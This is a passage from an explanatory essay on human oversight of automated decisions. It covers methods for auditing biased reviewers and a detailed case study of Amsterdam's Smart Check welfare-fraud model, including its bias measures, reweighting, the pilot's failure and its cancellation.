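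The last of these reasons is the strongest. A family that has lost its income may reasonably want someone to listen, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. The accountability argument is weaker, because a reviewer whose targets leave her no real choice only takes the blame for decisions she doesn't control.

Gaudeul and colleagues accept Green's case for oversight by institutions but warn that it can fail for the same reason as oversight by individuals. If an employer's unwritten rules favour some applicants, its compliance committee will probably follow those rules too. The interviews give some support for this, since the professionals deferred to their employers' wishes. Green's requirement of public review would help by bringing in people from outside the organisation. But his proposal covers government agencies, so it would do little for oversight of private lenders and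 employers.

Wilson and colleagues found more automation bias than the Commission did, but they do not want to remove people from hiring decisions either. They recommend testing the person and the system together, since testing the algorithm alone cannot show how people will respond to it. In a related Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, they argue that rules requiring a person in the decision do not address the system's influence on that person.

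### Checking the reviewers

The EDPS distinguishes between meaningful oversight, in which a person is actively involved and has the power to act, and effective oversight, which improves the outcome. A conscientious caseworker can provide meaningful oversight without improving the outcome. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously and rigorously assess whether human control works, because without such assessment human control may even worsen the effects on the people concerned.

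Counting overrides and errors is not enough for such an assessment, because human review can make decisions more accurate but less fair. Suppose the benefits office's model wrongly refuses 200 families, 100 of which have a member who has been ill. Caseworkers review the refusals, but they more readily believe applicants whose payslips are complete, so they correct 80 mistakes for the other families and only 20 for the families with illness. Wrong refusals fall from 200 to 100, but the share that affects families with illness rises from half to 80%.

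To find this out, the office would have to recheck a random sample of refusals, including ones that caseworkers left alone, and record which applicants had been ill. It could also add some old files with known answers to the caseworkers' daily work. If half of these had a deliberately wrong recommendation, the office could measure how often each caseworker caught the mistake, and whether she did so equally often for every group. The office would have to tell staff about these tests, and the results would be more useful for training than for punishment, since a caseworker who fears the test may start overruling good advice.

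The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the unit behind the Commission's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A caseworker could then see that she has refused one in ten of the people from group B whom the model would approve, and nobody from group A. The summary also recommends that reviewers document and explain each override. That would help expose prejudice, but if the office asks for reasons only when a caseworker disagrees with the model, agreeing becomes the quicker choice. The office could avoid this by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of agreements.

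## Amsterdam's Smart Check, where officials had all three kinds of access

Officials in Amsterdam could see the training data, read the model and compare its choices across groups when they reviewed Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications for further investigation. None of the reviewers in the experiments and offices described above could do all three. The officials also had a strong reason to look for unfairness, because the team expected the city to cancel the project if they could not correct any bias they found.

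Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep recipients from falling into debt by having to repay money they were not entitled to, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

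Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening, flag fewer people and be right about more of them. It forecast that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

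A flag alone did not lead to a refusal. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

### The training cases and the inputs

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city acknowledged that its staff had interpreted the label subjectively.

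The model was an "explainable boosting machine". Like the lender's points table, it adds up a separate, readable contribution from each input. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

### The first version

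To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged. The rechecks had no consequences for the applicants. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

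Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of bias for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

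Dutch applicants fared worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it argued that the last measure was mainly about efficiency.

The choice is defensible, but it does not treat innocent people in the two groups alike. The figures imply that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with about 53% of Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged from 17.68% to the Dutch 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

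The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the data

The team tried to correct the bias by giving some training cases more weight than others. Suppose a city has 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western files, and its staff labelled 400 of the Western files and 600 of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. If each of the 400 counts as 1.25 files and each of the 600 as 0.83, both groups have 500. The remaining files get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, so each group again has 500. An input that only indicates someone's origin then no longer helps the model predict the label.

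Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong, the last measure in the table, also widened. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it describes such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. The proofs rule out meeting every measure at once, but a poor model can sometimes improve on several together.

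### The live pilot

The city then let the model screen nearly 1,600 real applications, with real consequences. Sources give start dates between April and June 2023 and end dates in July or August.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city told the reporters that it had not included parenthood in its own bias analysis.

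A sample of 1,600 may be too small to settle whether the gap between women and men was real. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, chance would do so about one time in 200. In both cases, the rate for women is 22% higher than the rate for men.

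The model also increased the number of investigations it was supposed to reduce. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. The training data may explain this, because half of the files in it were worth investigating and the model's scores fit a population with that proportion. If only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, the odds implied by each score must be divided by about 13. An applicant who scored exactly 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

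Accounts differ on how the model compared with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased and the chance that a flagged application warranted investigation barely changed. The City of Amsterdam's project summary says the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The summary gives no figures, while Lighthouse Reports used counts that the city had calculated for it, so the Lighthouse Reports account is better supported.

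Neither account is based on a clean comparison. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city could not compare the two on the same applications, and could compare the pilot only with earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different. The Pulitzer Center, however, says a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

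### Who objected and who stopped it

The earliest organised opposition came from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives that advised the city on welfare. Officials presented the model to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It called the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and objected that using year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory. The team removed age and cut the number of inputs, but continued the project.

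Others had approved Smart Check, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte. The elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, when officials had been working on it for years.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups exposed, such as women with a migration background. The figures Lighthouse Reports obtained cover each characteristic separately, so they cannot show whether de Zwart was right about combinations of characteristics. In November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

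Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not meet its condition of ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty. Groot Wassink later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify, and that parties would rightly have criticised it. On 17 April 2024 council members agreed to end the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

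### What found the unfairness

Access to the inputs helped early on. The Participation Council needed only a list of inputs to object to year of birth. But once the team had removed the obvious problems, nobody could have identified the remaining bias from the model alone, even though each input's contribution was visible. For example, the contribution of "number of addresses" does not show who changes address most often.

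The training data gave officials reason to suspect that the model would be biased, but didn't show which groups it would treat unfairly. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a lab at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, pointed out that a model trained on past investigations can inherit past biases. But the first model was harder on men and foreigners, whereas the caseworkers had been harder on women and Dutch nationals.

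Comparing outcomes across groups revealed both biases. To make these comparisons, the city needed the model's decisions, the applicants' sex and nationality, and investigators' findings on whether each flagged application really had a problem. The city also needed access to the training data in order to reweight it.

The city collected its first set of outcomes without harming anyone, because the rechecks had no consequences. It could have tested the reweighted model the same way on new applications before sending anyone to investigators. That would have taken months longer, and the model might still have behaved differently later, but its errors would not have affected the applicants in the trial.

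Even with access to the data, someone had to decide which groups to check. The city could have checked how its system treated parents but did not. Journalists did so after making a public records request, which the city answered immediately. Because European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that it knows of. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and they note that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

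Finding unfairness was not enough to stop the project. The first bias led to a repair, and after the second, some of the team wanted to go on. The Participation Council, which could only advise, had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did. Groot Wassink had the authority to stop the project and also had to defend it in public. In Rotterdam, where nobody used the script that checked for over-represented groups, the model stayed in use for about four years. Two cities are too few to show how much of the difference came from access and how much from officials' fear of another scandal, which probably also explains much of Amsterdam's openness.

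### Back to the caseworkers

When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has its own biases.

The city has not examined the caseworkers nearly as closely. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city concedes that it cannot prevent bias in the handling of applications, since everyone has biases. It relies on optional training and on a second employee to check every decision, but neither is likely to reveal a difference between groups.

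The letter also announced a more promising step, a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The city could then compare how often people in each group make mistakes with how often caseworkers suspect them. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

The city commissioned an inquiry into its welfare department after an anonymous letter alleged racism there. According to the City of Amsterdam's 2024 briefing *Bespreken raadsinformatiebrief afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen*, the inquiry concerned the treatment of staff, not the selection of applicants. The inquiry could not confirm the accusations against 13 named employees but found signs of discrimination in the department.

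Complaints are unlikely to fill the gap, because applicants see only their own cases. The city recorded 301 complaints about how its welfare staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. Since 2020, only four such complaints have had the word "discrimination" in their subject descriptions.

### Should the city have continued, or never begun?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He had a stronger case than the headlines about a failed algorithm suggest, because the team knew of one likely fault, the low threshold, and how to fix it. They could also measure and adjust the model's bias, which nobody was doing for the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Groot Wassink required certainty that there was no unintended discrimination, a condition the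 caseworkers could not have met either.

But the pilot did not show that the model was better than the caseworkers, and the city had already repaired one bias and then found another, so it had little reason to expect a second repair to last. More testing did not require live applicants, so the city could have stopped the pilot and continued the research, but it chose to end both. The city did not object to algorithms in general. In October 2023, the month before Groot Wassink's decision, the City of Amsterdam (2023) told its audit office that doing without them entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and gave checks on parking payments as an example of their benefits.

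Critics who think the city should never have started Smart Check give reasons that do not depend on the pilot's results. Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination. By itself, that argument would also count against caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated, and had always said so, but she objected that the city was putting its effort into suspecting people when they needed higher benefits and less paperwork. De Zwart doubts that it is legitimate to judge citizens by what other people did in the past, however accurate the model is.

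Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, finds it hard to say whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. This is a problem for anyone who wants proof of fairness before launch, and it makes the harm done by each wrong flag matter more.

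De Zwart suggested that the city use the same techniques to build a model that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This would do less harm, because people picked out by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. The model could still be unfair, for instance by overlooking more of the entitled people in one group than in another, so the city would have to test for that.
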